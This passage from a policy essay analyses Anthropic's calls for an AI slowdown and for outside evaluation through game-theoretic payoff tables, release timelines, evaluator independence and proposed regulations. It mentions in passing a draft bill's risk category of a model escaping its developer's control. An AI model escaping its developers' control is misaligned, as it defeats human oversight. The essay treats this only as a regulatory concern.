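A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October is some evidence for Carney's view. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An official who thought a model had a 5 percent chance of causing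 a disaster within the next two years might have had trouble calling that risk imminent.

The draft would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Six weeks later, Amodei opposed broad preemption in the second essay and wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. Criticism may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been a starting point for negotiation. The best test will be the next bill Anthropic supports.

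Tabarrok and Carney may both be right. A company can help write a law without controlling the people who will enforce it, and the law may still be good. But Carney's theory is more useful to a legislator, because it gives her a reason to look for what the company's draft leaves out.

### Would a worried company slow down alone?

Sacks assumes that a company that feared its own models would slow down regardless of what its rivals did. To test this, suppose Anthropic and one equally capable rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for Anthropic, and the rival's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

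| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows down, Anthropic gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, Anthropic gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for Anthropic in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Financial Express made the same argument without numbers when it wrote that nobody in an arms race wants to be the first to slow down.

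Anthropic can have these scores even if it is worried. Suppose each company that slows down makes the world safer, which is worth 0.5 to both companies. If only one slows down, the other takes customers and influence worth 1.5 from it. Each company scores 2 when both race, so Anthropic gets 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1 if it slows down alone. If both slow down, each gets 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

The 0.5 measures how much safer the world becomes when one company slows down, which can be very little even if the danger is great. If the rival would build the same dangerous system a few weeks later, Anthropic could be terrified and still think stopping alone was pointless.

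A law can change the result. If companies expect a penalty of more than 1 for racing, each does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. A worried company therefore has good reason to ask for a law that binds everyone, even while it refuses to slow down first.

A company with no safety concerns could have the same four scores. If it were ahead, a joint slowdown might save it money and preserve its lead, so it too would refuse to slow down alone and would lobby for a law. Neither refusing to go first nor asking for a law therefore proves whether a company's safety concerns are sincere.

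Sacks could reply that the loss of 1.5 is far too high for a company with a big lead. A company that is a year ahead and slows down by two months is still ten months ahead. If it lost only 0.25, slowing down alone would give it 2 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, more than the 2 it gets if both race. If the rival also slowed down, it would get 3 by slowing down and only 2.75 by racing. Such a company should slow down whatever its rival does, and if it refused, we could reasonably doubt that it was worried.

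The dispute partly depends on how far ahead the leaders are. According to WPXI, Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Amodei has a reason to call the leads short, and Sacks has a reason to call them long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is hostile to Amodei but contains evidence for his estimate. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and a Chinese model released that month scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

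But the article also reports, citing people familiar with internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. If that's true, their lead over everyone else may be larger than the public rankings suggest, but it would not give either of them a large lead over the other. Sacks addressed the two companies together, and they could probably both slow down without losing much. To do that, they would have to trust each other or make an agreement, and an agreement would raise antitrust problems.

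We would also need to know how much a company loses by falling behind. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He thinks this works best for the leader, so Anthropic would lose some influence over safety, as well as some revenue, if it slowed down. But he concedes in a footnote that it also works for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz adds that a leader who races makes everyone else race harder. Both points weaken the case for staying ahead.

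Companies can also escape the dilemma without a law if they make the choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but then loses 1 in every later round because both go back to racing. Cheating leaves the company worse off overall if it values each round at more than half as much as the one before. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, but training runs are secret. Amodei therefore has a good reason to start with evaluators, whom he calls the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

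Alaga and Schuett had proposed a more formal arrangement in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. Everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. Because the others also pause, a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind by admitting it. But companies would still need to trust the tests, and an agreement to stop work together could raise the same antitrust problem.

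### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, though it restricted Mythos to organisations it had vetted. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. This describes the essay accurately. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence about whether it has slowed down.

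METR's measurements will eventually be better evidence. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI's contribution to the research might account for 80 percent of the increase. This supports Amodei's warning that AI is speeding up AI research, though it also shows his company doing what he warned about. Most of the work METR measured must have come before his call to slow down, so its next measurement will be a fairer test.

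Anthropic has come closest to doing what Sacks asked by delaying its next model. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks later. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is about half its lead. The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Smaller research projects are continuing. Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are to follow.

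One critic on X suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as moral restraint. Freedom Bunker quotes him, but also reports that in late October Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, which it attributed to protecting against theft. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so this explanation deserves more trust than the same claim in an essay. The October date also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the explanation on 30 November. The model may still have been late for ordinary reasons too. An evaluator could check whether Anthropic was otherwise ready to start in November.

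Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may not use the model for research on making the next generation more capable, but they may use it for security and safety research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

This 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, it can use each model to help build the next for 106 days after a 14-day wait, but for only 30 days after a 90-day wait. The company can still use the older model during the wait, but the longer wait would slow research much more.

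The gap is what the payoff table predicts for a worried company with close rivals, although it looks hypocritical. Anthropic loses ground every day it waits alone, but if the law makes all American companies wait, it loses ground only to foreign ones. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might also choose 14 days, particularly if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway.

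Anthropic says it has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It announced the pause three weeks after releasing its most powerful models and 11 days after selling its shares, so it has lost little by pausing so far. It will lose more if a competitor releases a better model during the pause.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent, and several conservative outlets repeated the charge. If METR is not independent, it is a poor choice to verify that Anthropic has slowed down, whatever Amodei's motives are.

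Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) reports that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano. METR confirms this. It was the centre's evaluation project until it became a separate organisation in late 2023. Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI, as Townhall also notes. Anthropic's announcement names him among the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and records that he left in April 2024 for a government job. For a few months in 2023, Christiano both led METR's parent organisation and helped oversee Anthropic. That was a conflict of interest, but it ended more than two years before Amodei's essay.

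Townhall adds that METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano. This supports the complaint that people in AI safety are closely connected, but a tie to Christiano isn't a tie to Anthropic. The article also reports that donors close to effective altruism have supported METR's "broader orbit" and invested in Anthropic. This would be the most serious tie if the same people paid METR's salaries and owned Anthropic shares, because a METR report that damaged Anthropic would lose them money. But "broader orbit" could also mean other groups with similar interests. METR has long said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing.

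Hot Air goes much further, claiming that Anthropic and people close to it directly control the institutions that would oversee AI. The ties described above don't show control. METR denies the milder charge made in Townhall.

METR's reports are better evidence of its independence than its social connections are. METR published the investigation of the July attack, and its finding about Anthropic's speed was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. It also questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but agreed the risk was low. A friendly evaluator might also have questioned the methods, but would have been less likely to publish the finding about speed. However, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so even a completely independent evaluator might not have been able to tell the public much more.

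The more serious problem is that METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is understaffed and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Karpf also worries that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply to join them, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. His argument would also apply to an evaluator who had never met anyone at Anthropic.

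Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, rather than METR as its first embedded evaluator, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Faculty is outside the circle that Townhall complains about, but Accenture has a different conflict of interest. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Critics who look only for friends and relatives could miss this conflict, even though a business partner may have more to lose from a harsh report than an old acquaintance would.

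Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

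The companies do have secrets to protect. An evaluator who learns how Anthropic trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, deliberately or not. But judging whether a model is safe may require the same information, and a company that decides what is confidential can hide bad news by calling it a trade secret. Another precaution under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but also make it harder to compare the companies' unreleased models and find out how large their leads are.

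Company staff may also fear talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, evaluators working inside a company will learn little if employees fear being fired for talking to them.

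Mowshowitz called the promise of employee-like access excellent, but he thinks it has not been fully kept. He attributes this mostly to the burden and annoyance of protecting secrets, not to bad faith.

Anthropic had already proposed a better system in June. Under that framework, as The Decoder describes it, companies would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty falls short of that standard because Anthropic chose the evaluator itself and the evaluator's owner is a business partner. A legislator could write the June rule into a bill and see whether Anthropic still supported it.

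### Which proposals would bind Anthropic?

The table sets out what the principles in the second essay would cost Anthropic, and what they leave to the people who administer them.

| Proposal | What it would cost Anthropic | What depends on the administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Little, since it already makes them, though reports of incidents could embarrass it | Whether anyone can reject a poor assessment |
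| Testing, with power to block | Potentially the loss of a whole model | What counts as an unacceptable risk, and whom the government licenses to judge it |
| Embedded evaluators | Some loss of secrecy | Who chooses them, pays them and edits their reports |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | A wait about four to six times as long as its own | Which models count as much more capable, and when to extend the wait |
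| Safety standards tied to capability | Possible delays to training or release | Where to set the levels, and what protection is enough |
| Continued liability and stricter state laws | Lawsuits and further duties, even if it complies with federal law | Little, since courts and states would decide |

Part of Sacks's complaint was that the companies wanted an approval process that would replace product liability, but Amodei wants both, as the last row shows. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for immunity from lawsuits in return for accepting regulation.

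The power to block a model would constrain Anthropic most if officials were willing to use it. Under the October draft, they could have used it only against an imminent disaster. The second essay's wording is broader, but "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning. A timid agency might never find a risk unacceptable, and a hostile one might use the power to punish a company the president disliked. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, so the company has reason to take that possibility seriously.

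The waiting period is easier to judge because a company can't dispute whether 60 days have passed, although it could try to avoid the rule by building many slightly better models, none of which counts as much more capable. The wait would also be a long delay in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would slow the leader and the companies behind it equally if they all release models at about the same rate, so it might preserve Anthropic's lead over its American rivals while reducing its lead over Chinese ones.

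Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. His claim about keeping others out is weak, because the principles cover only companies with models at or near the frontier. His point about officials is stronger, because Anthropic, Google and a future competitor could all read the same law and not know how strict it would be until they knew who would enforce it.
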